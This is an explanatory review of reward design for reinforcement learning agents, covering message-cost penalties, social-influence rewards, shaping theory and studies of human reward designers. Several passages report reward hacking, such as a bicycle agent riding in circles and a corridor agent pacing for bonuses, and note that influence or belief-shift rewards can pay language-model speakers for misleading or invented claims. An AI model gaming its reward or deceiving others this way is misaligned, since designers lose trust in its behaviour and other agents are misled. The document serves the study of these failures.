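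Kapoor and colleagues also added their method to four existing multi-agent systems and tested them on pursuit, traffic and football games. The method cut the number of bits sent by at least a factor of ten, usually without lowering success. The original systems left a lot of room for reduction because they sent every number at 32 bits.

### Pricing the spread of a message

Zhang, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol*, penalize what they call message entropy. Each message is a list of numbers. The method ignores the signs, divides each number by the total, and calculates entropy as if the results were probabilities. A message of (1, 1, 1, 1) has an entropy of 2 bits, while (4, 0, 0, 0) and (9, 0, 0, 0) both have 0 bits, even though an agent could convey a great deal by varying that first number. So the penalty encourages agents to concentrate a message in a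 few numbers, but doesn't limit how much information they send.

The researchers tested it on five simulated cars that had to cross a junction without colliding, with five existing communication systems, each trained three times. With one round of messages per step, the best success rate rose in four systems, for example from 79% to 98% in TarMAC, and fell from 97% to 96% in the fifth. The number of messages stayed about the same. One setting that penalised entropy too heavily did much worse than the others and varied more between runs.

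Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps because it leaves fewer possible protocols to search and gives training a more focused signal. They say it grows stronger as the agents succeed, like the charge in LazImpa. However, their formula multiplies the entropy by 1 minus half the success rate, so for a given weight the penalty weakens as the agents succeed. A related version, *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and Zhong, 2025), also penalises agents for sending messages similar to one another's, to encourage each to contribute something different.

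## A reward for messages that change what others do

A penalty for each symbol sent can improve a code that already works, but two agents first have to leave the equilibrium in which the speaker sends random symbols and the listener ignores them.

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) explain in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* why a lucky accident often doesn't get agents communicating. If the task has a single best policy without communication, a listener should ignore messages that are close to random. Suppose item A comes up 70% of the time and item B 30%, both agents get a reward of 1 when the listener names the right item, and the speaker happens to lean slightly towards X for A and Y for B. A listener that hears Y should still answer A, because A was much more likely to begin with. Answering B is better only once the speaker picks the matching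 symbol more than 70% of the time. Until then, the listener should always answer A, and both agents get an average reward of 0.7 whatever the speaker sends. The usual bonus for varied output makes this worse, because it pushes the speaker back towards random symbols.

One way out is to reward communication itself, before it has earned the agents anything in the task.

### Paying a speaker for its influence

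Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents the reward

r = α e + β c

where e is the ordinary reward from the environment, c measures how much the agent changed what others did, and α and β are weights. For a message, the training program calculates c as follows:

1. It takes the message the agent sent and works out the probability that a listener will now choose each of its actions.
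2. It does the same for every message the agent might have sent in that situation.
3. It averages the results of step 2, weighting each message by how likely the agent was to send it. This gives the listener's action probabilities if it hadn't known which message the agent chose.
4. It measures how far the probabilities in step 1 are from that average, and adds up the results for all listeners.

The measure in step 4 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For one listener it is the sum, over the listener's actions a, of

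p(a | m) × ln( p(a | m) / p(a) )

where p(a | m) is the probability of the action given the message and p(a) is the average from step 3.

Suppose a speaker is equally likely to send X or Y. After X the listener goes left with probability 0.9, and after Y with probability 0.1. The average is 0.5, so sending X earns

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.37

in units called nats, which simply means that the logarithm is the natural one. Sending Y also earns 0.37. If the listener ignored the messages, both would earn 0, and if it always obeyed them, both would earn ln 2, or 0.69.

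The speaker gets a larger reward for a rarer message. If it sends X nine times out of ten and the listener responds as before, the listener's average moves to 0.82. The reward is then only 0.03 for each X and 1.24 for each Y, and the speaker's average reward falls to 0.15. So with this listener, the influence term is highest on average when the speaker uses both messages equally often, whether or not there are two equally common things to report.

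### Five agents and a supply of apples

Jaques and colleagues tested this on two five-agent games in which each agent sees only part of the map. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, so agents that pick too quickly destroy the supply. In both games, an agent does best in the short run by letting the others do the cleaning or limit their picking.

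At each step every agent also sent one symbol, which all the others saw at the next step. Each network had two outputs, one for moving around and one for choosing symbols. The researchers trained the first only on e and the second on αe + βc. In other experiments they rewarded influence through ordinary actions, with no message channel. These are the final rewards of all five agents together, for the best settings the researchers found:

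| | Cleanup | Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard agents, no channel | 89 | 485 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through actions, estimated by each agent | 392 | 588 |

The standard agents used A3C, a common reinforcement learning algorithm at the time. A fairer comparison is with agents that had the same message channel but trained it only on e. The paper's table of final scores omits these agents, but its learning curves show that the agents with the influence reward scored well above them for most of training in both games. In Cleanup, the best value of α for the message output was 0, so the most successful agents learned which symbols to send without any reward for apples.

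The agents could influence each other without the channel. In one Cleanup run, the only agent with an influence reward learned to move only when it was heading for an apple, so its movements showed agents with a different view that an apple had appeared.

The first two influence rows have a practical drawback because the training program needs access to the listener's policy to calculate c. In the last row, each agent instead learned to predict the others' actions and estimated its own influence from those predictions. This method doesn't require agents to know what the others earned, whereas a shared reward does.

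The total score in Harvest can be misleadingly high when one agent never learns to pick apples, because the other four then find it easier to harvest sustainably. Jaques and colleagues therefore excluded runs in which this happened, as earlier work had done. They also weighted the totals by how equally the agents shared the reward, and the influence agents still scored higher.

### Rewarding each side separately

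Jaques and colleagues reward the speaker when its message changes what the listener does. Eccles and colleagues instead give each agent its own training term, one based on positive signalling for the speaker and one based on positive listening for the listener.

For positive signalling, the messages should vary overall but depend on what the speaker has seen. Entropy, the measure of uncertainty from the bit charges above, captures both. The speaker's training term rewards

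λ × H(m) − (H(m | x) − target)²

where H(m) is the entropy of the speaker's messages over all situations, H(m | x) is their entropy in a given situation x, and λ is a weight. One might expect the target to be zero, so that the situation fully determined the message. Eccles and colleagues found that training then got stuck in poor solutions, and set the target at about half the maximum entropy.

With two equally common situations and two symbols, the maximum is ln 2, so the target is about 0.35. A speaker reaches it by sending X 89% of the time in one situation and Y 89% of the time in the other. Its messages are then evenly split overall, which maximises the first part of the term. A speaker that chooses each symbol by coin toss also splits its messages evenly but misses the target. A speaker that always sends X misses the target and scores zero on the first part.

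For positive listening, the researchers run the listener's own network a second time with the messages blanked out, and train it to predict, without them, what the listener does when it can read them. The listener then earns the sum, over its actions, of

| p(a | messages) − p(a | no messages) |

In the example above, where X raises the chance of going left from 0.5 to 0.9, this comes to 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

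A listener that reacts to messages can earn less reward at first. In the game where A comes up 70% of the time, if the listener answers A to X and B to Y while the speaker is still sending random symbols, it is right half the time. It then earns 0.5 instead of the 0.7 it would get by always answering A. But the speaker can now raise the reward from 0.5 to 1 by making its symbols informative, whereas it had nothing to gain from this when the listener ignored them.

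The researchers first tried this on a sum. The speaker saw a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 symbols, and the listener saw another digit and had to give the total. A listener that can only guess the speaker's digit is right a tenth of the time. They counted a run as good if its final reward passed 0.2, and ran each version 50 times:

| Added term | Good runs | Final reward in good runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
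| None | 0% | – |
| Social influence | 0% | – |
| Positive listening | 88% | 0.92 |
| Positive signalling | 98% | 0.99 |
| Both | 100% | 0.98 |

The order in which the agents learned fits the explanation. With the listening term, the speaker stood to gain from the channel first, and the listener followed. The order was reversed with the signalling term.

They then tried a longer task, Treasure Hunt, in which one agent can find treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but can't reach it, and the other can reach it but has to search for it. A run counted as good if it did better than all 50 runs without a channel. The share of good runs rose from 28% with no added term to 64% with the listening term, 84% with the signalling term and 94% with both. The average reward rose less, from 12.5 to 15.1, because many pairs stopped at a crude protocol. In the typical successful run, the finder reported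 only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel, so if it wasn't, its partner had to search the other three.

### Influence is not usefulness

The influence reward did not help with the adding task and gave no significant gain in Treasure Hunt. Eccles and colleagues think this is because the messages that influence a given listener most need not be related to what the speaker sees.

The earlier listener, which goes left with probability 0.9 after X and 0.1 after Y, illustrates this. Suppose treasure is equally likely to be on the left or the right, only the speaker knows which, and both agents receive a reward of 1 if the listener goes toward the treasure.

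| Speaker's policy | Task reward (e) | Influence reward (c) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X for left, Y for right | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Y for left, X for right | 0.1 | 0.37 |

A speaker can earn the same influence reward by helping, distracting or misleading its listener. Only the environment reward, e, can distinguish these cases, and setting its weight α to 0, the best setting in Cleanup, removes e from the total reward.

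Jaques and colleagues answer that messages must be useful to keep their influence, because the listener is learning too. They train its movements only on e, so it will come to ignore messages that don't help it, and a speaker that nobody follows earns no influence. A speaker that always swaps the symbols won't fool the listener for long either, since the listener can learn to reverse them.

Their data give this some support. An agent's influence rose above its own average in fewer than 10% of steps, which suggests that listeners were selective. Across 100 combinations of settings and random starts, agents that others influenced more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because a combination that trains well may produce agents that are better at both reading messages and picking apples.

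The argument also holds only if the listener keeps learning and meets the same speaker again. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail in one-off interactions, where a speaker that lies has no future influence to lose. It doesn't apply to influence through actions, since an agent can change what another does by getting in its way.

Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that the terms for signalling and listening have the same weakness. Most policies that score well on them get little reward in the task. A speaker can report accurately on something irrelevant, and most ways of reacting to messages do harm when the speaker has no sensible code yet. The researchers intended the terms only to get agents to start using the channel. The task reward then has to make the messages useful.

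### Messages that nobody acts on

Lowe and colleagues found signalling without listening in agents that played one-round games like the prisoner's dilemma, except that the researchers drew new payoffs for each round. Both agents saw all the payoffs, sent each other one message, and then acted at the same time.

The researchers measured speaker consistency, the information that an agent's message gives about its own next action. With two actions per agent it was 0.20, compared with 0.001 for random messages. When the researchers replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, the agents still learned to send equally consistent messages and earned practically the same reward, 1.42 instead of 1.43. Judging by consistency alone, an observer would probably have said that the agents were announcing their moves, even when none of their messages arrived.

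The cause was the design of the network, in which the same inner layers fed both the action and the message. Those layers had learned to sort the games by the action to take, so even an untrained message output tended to produce different symbols for different actions, with a consistency of 0.17. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for acting and messaging, the consistency fell to 0.03. In both cases, the listeners had little to gain from the messages, because they could predict the other agent's move about as well from the payoffs alone.

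Jaques and colleagues used a similar measure of consistency as evidence that the influence reward made communication more meaningful. Their agents also shared layers between the two outputs. The comparison agents had the same design but scored lower, so the design can't explain the whole difference, but the measure still doesn't show that other agents listened. They also found that symbols predicted the listener's next action, but only at moments of high influence. That result is partly automatic, because a moment counts as high-influence when a message changed the action.

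To test for communication, Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the message and watching what the other agent does. Switching the channel off after training is a worse test, because a neural network may fail on unfamiliar inputs even if the messages meant nothing. They also warn that an agent may exploit any single measure. This matters most when the measure is also the reward, because a high score for influence is then not independent evidence of communication.

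Eccles and colleagues did run such a test in Treasure Hunt. Partway through an episode, they replaced the finder's messages with the symbol most closely linked to one tunnel. In the typical run, the finder's partner reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when the messages were unchanged. Researchers still use both signalling and listening as checks, for example in Hu and Krishnamachari (2026), *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where agents have to cope with lost messages.

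### Pricing one message between language models

Agents built on language models can already read and write, so their messages have meaning from the start. Designers still have to decide which messages to reward.

One option is to reward a message only when it moves listeners towards the truth. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a version of the game Among Us in which crewmates discuss which player is secretly an imposter. After every message, the program asked each crewmate whom it would vote for. The speaker earned reward if its message shifted the other crewmates towards the real imposter, and a separate signal trained listeners to identify the imposter from the discussion. Crewmates trained with both signals won twice as often as those trained with standard reinforcement learning,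 and they learned to accuse suspects and give evidence. But the speaker's reward depends only on whether listeners move towards the right belief, so an invented sighting of the real imposter would work as well as a true one.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding models only for winning was unreliable in these games. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38. Rewards for narrower skills worked better, and one model's accuracy at inferring hidden teams in the game Avalon rose from 55% to 78%. Models also learned to steer other players' votes, but this depended more on how the reward defined success. The results are provisional, since the preprint describes one of its curves as a placeholder for an unfinished run.

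Another option is to reward a message for the difference it made to the final result. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Trace Is the State* with a method called C3. It goes back to the point where an agent wrote a message, has the agent write several alternatives, and runs the rest of the conversation to the end for each one. The credit for a message is its average final reward minus the average for the alternatives. In the treasure example, the message that sends the listener the right way leads to a reward of 0.9 and the other to 0.1. The helpful message therefore gets a credit of 0.8 and the misleading one −0.8, although both have an influence of 0.37. Chen and colleagues use influence only to check whether the next agent is paying attention at all.

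With four re-runs per alternative, C3's ranking of messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 re-runs. Two such reference rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so there was little room to do better. A network trained to predict the value of messages reached 0.29. The researchers also used C3 to train a two-agent team in which one agent plans and the other solves. Over five training runs, the team scored 8.28 percentage points higher on a set of mathematics problems than the stronger of two existing methods.

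Re-running is guaranteed to give the right answer only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. That guarantee fails if an agent has sent an email or changed a website that the program can't restore. More messages also require more re-runs. A budget of eight per problem, spread over five messages, leaves fewer than two for each, which is too few to compare.

A coarser method removes a whole agent. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) compare the team's result with what it would have been without that agent. They report gains that vary across models and datasets. Chen and colleagues object that this measures the value of the agent's presence rather than whether it chose a good message.

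There is little other evidence. Zhang (2026) collected 84 works in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* and classed only two as giving a signal to individual messages. C3 was the only one that estimated what would have happened with a different message. The collection does not cover the whole field, but *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language model training, has a similar gap, with only six of its 69 papers about several agents. C3's own training result comes from two agents that both gain from a correct answer, so neither had a reason to mislead the other.

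## How a bonus for progress can change the best behaviour

Eccles and colleagues rewarded signalling and listening only to get agents started, and relied on the task reward for the rest of the learning. Similarly, when a single agent's real reward comes too rarely to learn from, designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. The added rewards can make learning faster, but they can also change which behaviour earns the most reward.

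### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At each moment the agent chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. When the task was only to balance, a penalty for falling over was enough. In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (1998), an article for Danish readers, Randløv reports that the agent fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

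An agent that has only just learned to balance a bicycle will rarely reach a goal by accident, so the researchers rewarded it for moving towards the goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, because it received the reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and no penalty on the part that headed away. It could therefore keep collecting rewards without ever reaching the goal. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes this case and a similar one in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

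The same thing happens in a corridor. Suppose the agent starts two steps from a goal worth 2, every step succeeds, and reaching the goal ends the walk. Gamma is 0.9. With no bonus, going straight to the goal returns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and pacing back and forth returns nothing. Now add a bonus of 1 for each step closer:

- Going straight returns 1 + 0.9 × (1 + 2) = 3.7.
- Pacing for ever returns 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.656 + ... = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26.

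The best policy is now to pace, so a better learning algorithm would only make the agent more reliable at not reaching the goal.

In this corridor the best policy changes only when the bonus exceeds about 0.54 per step, so a smaller bonus would have been safe. But that limit depends on how much the agent discounts the future, and with gamma at 0.99 it drops to about 0.04. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives a similar calculation for an agent that crosses a grid and has to turn around before it can walk back. One lap between two neighbouring cells takes six actions and earns a bonus of only 0.118. But with gamma at 0.99, repeating the lap forever earns a discounted total of about 2.0, which is comparable to the return for reaching the goal.

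### Patches that almost work

One partial fix is to give each bonus only once. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) did this for an agent that moved between street-level panoramas. Within 200 metres of the goal, the agent received early rewards, which rose from zero at 200 metres to the full goal reward at 100 metres, where it counted as having arrived. It could collect the early reward only once per location, and only while getting closer to the goal. This stopped it from circling the goal, but the researchers note that a longer route could still earn slightly more than a short one, because it could pass more locations that gave rewards. They reported only the rewards for reaching the goal, so the early rewards didn't inflate their results.

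Another fix is to penalise the agent for moving away from the goal. The goal tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of test environments, reward the agent in proportion to how much closer it has just moved and penalise it at the same rate for moving away. This works in the corridor, where pacing now earns 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − ... = 0.53 and going straight still earns 3.7.

It can fail when there is a wall in the way. Suppose the goal is still two steps away in a straight line, but that path is a dead end after one step. The only real route leads four steps away from the goal and then six steps towards it. An agent that walks into the dead end and stays there earns 1. An agent that takes the real route pays for four steps, earns the bonus for six later ones, and collects the goal's 2 on the tenth step:

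−3.44 + 3.07 + 0.77 = 0.41

(The separate terms are rounded.) On the route that reaches the goal, the penalties come first and the bonuses come later, when discounting has reduced them, so the symmetrical bonus has a negative total. The dead end is now the best policy, although without the bonus it would be worth 0 and the route to the goal would be worth 0.77.

### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for each move from s to s' add

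F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the original reward. Their theorem is that this never changes which policies are best, whatever numbers the designer picks for Φ. This is potential-based shaping.

To see why, add up the bonuses along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, ..., with the usual discount:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + ...

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. This leaves −Φ(s₀) and a final term. On an endless path, the final term shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. If the path ends, the term is zero if the final state has a potential of 0. The bonuses then add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started but not on what it did. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

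If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, then in the open corridor the first step towards the goal earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, the second earns 0 + 1 = 1, and stepping back from the middle cell earns 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8.

| Bonus in the corridor | Going straight | Pacing | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 1 for each step closer | 3.7 | 5.26 | −1.56 |
| Potential-based | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

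Both policies gain exactly 2, which is −Φ at the start. The same bonus also fixes the example with the wall, where the real route is now worth 2.77 and the dead end 2. The difference of 0.77 is the same as with no bonus. The symmetrical bonus lacked the factor γ in front of Φ(s').

Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change to the reward that doesn't meet the condition may make a worse policy look best, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number. The symmetrical bonus, for example, is harmless in the open corridor but harmful behind the wall.

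A time limit weakens the guarantee slightly, because it can stop an episode in a state whose potential isn't zero. For a limit of 324 steps, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* calculates that the bonus can change the difference between two policies' returns by at most 2γ³²⁴ times the largest absolute value of the potential. With γ = 0.99, that is about 0.08 times that value.

### What the designer still has to supply

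The theorem holds for any Φ, including useless ones. The ideal potential for each state is the best return available from there, which is 1.8 at the start of the corridor, 2 in the middle and 0 once the walk is over. With the bonus included, the reward is then exactly 0 for every correct step and negative for every mistake (−0.38 for stepping back from the middle), so an agent could learn what to do from single steps. But the designer would have to solve the problem first to know this potential.

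A potential based on a guess, such as the distance to the goal, can reward steps in the wrong direction. When the agent is behind the wall, using minus the straight-line distance as the potential gives a bonus of 1.1 for stepping into the dead end and −0.7 for the first step of the real route. Using minus the length of the walkable route instead gives 0.1 for the dead end and 1.9 for the real route. Both potentials leave the best policy unchanged. The second should make that policy much easier to find, but the designer needs a map to calculate it.

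Many learning algorithms estimate the return that each action will bring, called its Q-value, and update the estimate after every step. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that adding potential-based rewards produces the same updates as keeping the original rewards and starting with Q-values based on the potential. The potential is therefore a first guess that experience corrects, so it speeds up learning if the guess is good and slows it down if the guess is bad. Potential-based rewards barely help the version of REINFORCE that credits every action with the return of the whole episode, because they only add the constant −Φ(s₀) to that return.

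Even a sensible guess can send an agent in the wrong direction for a while. Suppose a pit lies next to the start of the corridor, and falling in ends the walk with no reward. The potential rises from −2 to 0, so the fall earns an immediate bonus of 2, while a step towards the goal earns only 1.1. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* finds the same problem in a grid with lava. Halfway along the path, stepping into lava earns a bonus of about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Lava is still never the best choice over a whole episode, because the bonuses add up to the same total on either path and only reaching the goal brings the real reward. But an agent that hasn't yet found the goal has no experience of that reward.

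Another oddity of this potential, according to the paper, is that the agent earns a small bonus for standing still or bumping into a wall, and the bonus grows with distance from the goal. Shifting the potential up can help. If Φ is 2 minus the distance, and still 0 when the walk ends, then neither standing still at the start nor entering the pit earns anything. But the final step now has a bonus of −1, so reaching the goal earns 1 instead of 2, which weakens the most important signal.

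The original theorem also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training, though later work has extended its guarantee to some potentials that change over time. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that current systems often revise their added rewards as they learn, so designers have to check whether the guarantee still applies.

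And the theorem preserves the best policy for the original reward, whether or not that reward was any good. The agent that stayed at L in the three-cell corridor would go on doing so under any potential. (The same property makes it harder to infer a reward from behaviour.)

### Shaping with several agents

Devlin and Kudenko showed that potential-based shaping also preserves the Nash equilibria of a game, as Urgun and Gungor (2026) note in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*. This follows from the same cancellation. An agent that changes its policy while the others keep theirs gets the same total bonus, so if the change didn't increase its total reward without the bonus, it won't with the bonus either.

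Potential-based shaping also preserves the bad equilibria. Giving each agent the sum of both agents' rewards made cooperation the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma, but no potential-based bonus can do that. Babbling also remains an equilibrium in a signalling game.

However, shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose two agents stand in a hall between two rooms. Each enters one, and the episode ends on the next step. Each agent earns 1 if they meet in the left room, 2 if they meet in the right room, and nothing if they are apart. Meeting in either room is an equilibrium. Suppose each agent also has a potential of 1 in the right room and 0 elsewhere, with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent then gets a bonus of 0.9 for entering the right room and a penalty of 1 when the episode ends, which is worth 0.9 after discounting. The two cancel, so meeting on the left is still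 an equilibrium.

But an agent that updates its estimates after every step gets the 0.9 before it has learned about the penalty that follows. So both agents may try the right room more often at first, meet there, and then have a reason to keep going back. If the designer had put the potential on the left room, the same process could have led them to the worse equilibrium.

Urgun and Gungor note that someone still has to design a good potential by hand, which is difficult when several agents keep interfering with each other. They instead have a language model write the added rewards, and choose among its attempts using only the task reward.

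### Rewarding the gift or punishing the delay

Added rewards in multi-agent experiments often aren't potential-based, and small differences between them can matter a lot. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) put two agents in a small grid with two locked doors and one key. Each agent earns a reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one if both doors open. To get the larger reward, the first agent has to drop the key after using it. Each agent sees only the nine cells around it, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other agent left it there.

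All nine learning algorithms tested ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Several stopped dropping the key altogether. Simple policy-gradient agents did much better when their input included their own last action, which let them connect dropping the key with the reward that came later, but their success still varied widely.

Malenfant and Richards then changed the reward for these more successful agents:

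| Change to the reward | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A single reward of 1 for dropping the key after opening one's own door | Joint success rose faster |
| A penalty for every step spent holding the key after that | Agents seemed to avoid the key altogether |
| Small random rewards around the normal ones | Joint success fell severely |
| Only the individual rewards | Joint success disappeared |
| Only the joint reward | Joint success fell severely |

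The first two changes both seem to encourage the agent to let go of the key, but the penalty backfired. The paper doesn't explain why, but a rough calculation suggests an answer. An agent that picks among its six actions at random drops the key on one step in six, so it holds on for about five steps first. At 0.5 per step (the paper also gives the penalty as 1), the penalties add up to 2.5. Even if opening the door earned a full point, picking up the key would have lowered the total reward on average for an agent that hadn't yet learned to drop it. The agent can avoid the penalty by dropping the key promptly or by never picking it up, and the second is much easier to discover. By contrast, an agent can earn the reward for dropping the key only by first picking it up and opening its door, and it can earn that reward only once.

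These results come from the paper's supplement, which peer reviewers may not have checked. The agents still struggled when rewarded for exactly the right action, so the reward was only part of the problem.

### A different reward for a limited agent

Ng and colleagues asked how to add rewards without changing the best policy. But an agent with little foresight or computing time may never find that policy, so preserving it may not be what the designer needs most. Singh, Lewis and Barto therefore separated the evaluating reward, which defines good behaviour, from the guiding reward, which the agent learns or plans from. The optimal reward problem is to find the guiding reward that makes a particular agent do best according to the evaluating reward.

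The corridor shows why these two rewards might differ. This version also has a prize of 0.5 on the other side of the start, and reaching it ends the walk too. A short-sighted agent chooses whichever action earns the most on the next step, while a far-sighted one finds the policy with the highest return. The second and third columns show what the agent would earn for its first step in each direction. The last two show each agent's return under the original reward, which is what the designer cares about.

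| Guiding reward | Towards the goal | Small prize | Short-sighted agent | Far-sighted agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Plus 1 for each step closer | 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Plus potential, minus the distance | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Plus potential, 2 minus the distance | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The bonus leads the short-sighted agent to the goal but makes the far-sighted agent pace for ever. The first potential is safe for the far-sighted agent but doesn't help the short-sighted agent, which still takes the prize because ending the walk cancels the negative potential. The shifted potential happens to work for both agents, but the theorem gave no reason to choose it over the first.

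*Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) extended the problem to teams. All agents share one evaluating reward, but each can have its own guiding reward. If the designer can choose from a set of guiding rewards that includes the shared one, the best choice can't do worse than the shared one. That guarantee doesn't account for the computation needed to find the best choice, so the researchers set a harder test. Two agents that couldn't communicate planned each move by simulating possible futures within a limited computing time. They had to spend some of that time adjusting their own guiding rewards, while the comparison agents spent all of it planning with the team's reward.

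The agents that learned their own rewards did better in both of the small games tested, even with this cost included. Learning remained stable, although each agent's changes altered the other's problem. Separate rewards helped the agents specialise in different roles more than a shared reward did, whether the shared reward was given or learned.

This approach requires the designer to have a correct evaluating reward, because the search for a guiding reward has no other target. The guiding reward it finds is also specific to the agent. With the bonus of 1 for each step closer, even an agent that looks only three steps ahead fails to reach the goal. From the middle cell, going straight in earns 3, but stepping back, forward and then in earns 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.33. The agent therefore steps back, and when it returns to the middle it plans again and makes the same choice, so it never enters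 the goal. If a designer extended the short-sighted agent's foresight to three steps without changing its reward, its true return would fall from 1.8 to 0.

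## Reward functions written and revised for simulated robots

Designers usually find a guiding reward by experiment, in a process called iterative reward design. They propose a reward function, train a policy on it, evaluate the policy's behavior, revise the reward and repeat. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) mentions the process's joking name, "graduate student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the standard way to adjust a neural network's weights.

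Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two of them had used trial and error to design their most recent one. Seven had found the agent exploiting a loophole and changed the reward to close it, and 13 had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving before it was good enough.

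The evaluation step needs a measure separate from the reward function, because the return can't show whether a revised reward function is better than the last one. Doubling every reward, for example, doubles the return without changing the best policy. Six of the practitioners nevertheless plotted the return as one of their checks.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people go through the loop. Most were doctoral students, but seven were advanced undergraduates. A course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify as an expert. Each participant had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings.

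The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls in between. The agent lives for 200 steps, and the objective is to spend as many of them as possible not hungry. Eating works only if the agent isn't thirsty, and it keeps hunger away for one step. After a drink, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The participants set four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

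A reward of 1 for every step without hunger, and 0 otherwise, matches the objective exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants added other rewards. They couldn't have added a potential-based bonus, which depends on the move from one state to the next, because each of the four reward values they set applied to a single state.

Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each final reward function, so poor learning can't explain a poor result. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 led to the right policy when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) failed to encode the task.

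One participant's reward looked like this:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| **Not hungry** | 0.5 | 1 |

An agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking collects 0.5 per step. At the food it collects 1 per step, for an average of at most ten steps before it gets thirsty, so a meal gains it about 5 at most. It then has to walk back thirsty, at 0.55 less per step than it would have earned by the water. If the walk takes three steps, this costs 1.65 and the trip is worth making. If the walk takes nine steps, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids used, it costs 4.95, and the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty. The best policy is then to stay by the water and go hungry. (These sums ignore discounting.)

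The same participant had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water. Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards adding up over time, while 83% ranked the four states from best to worst and chose numbers to match. The ranking reasonably describes the states, but an agent can collect a small reward for a mediocre state repeatedly, as the agent in the corridor did by pacing back and forth.

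### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A reward function can also work well with one learning algorithm and badly with others. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely to do well on new data. They call a reward function overfit to an algorithm and its settings if some other reward function does worse with that algorithm and those settings but better across a wider range of them. Both comparisons use the true objective, which here is the number of steps without hunger.

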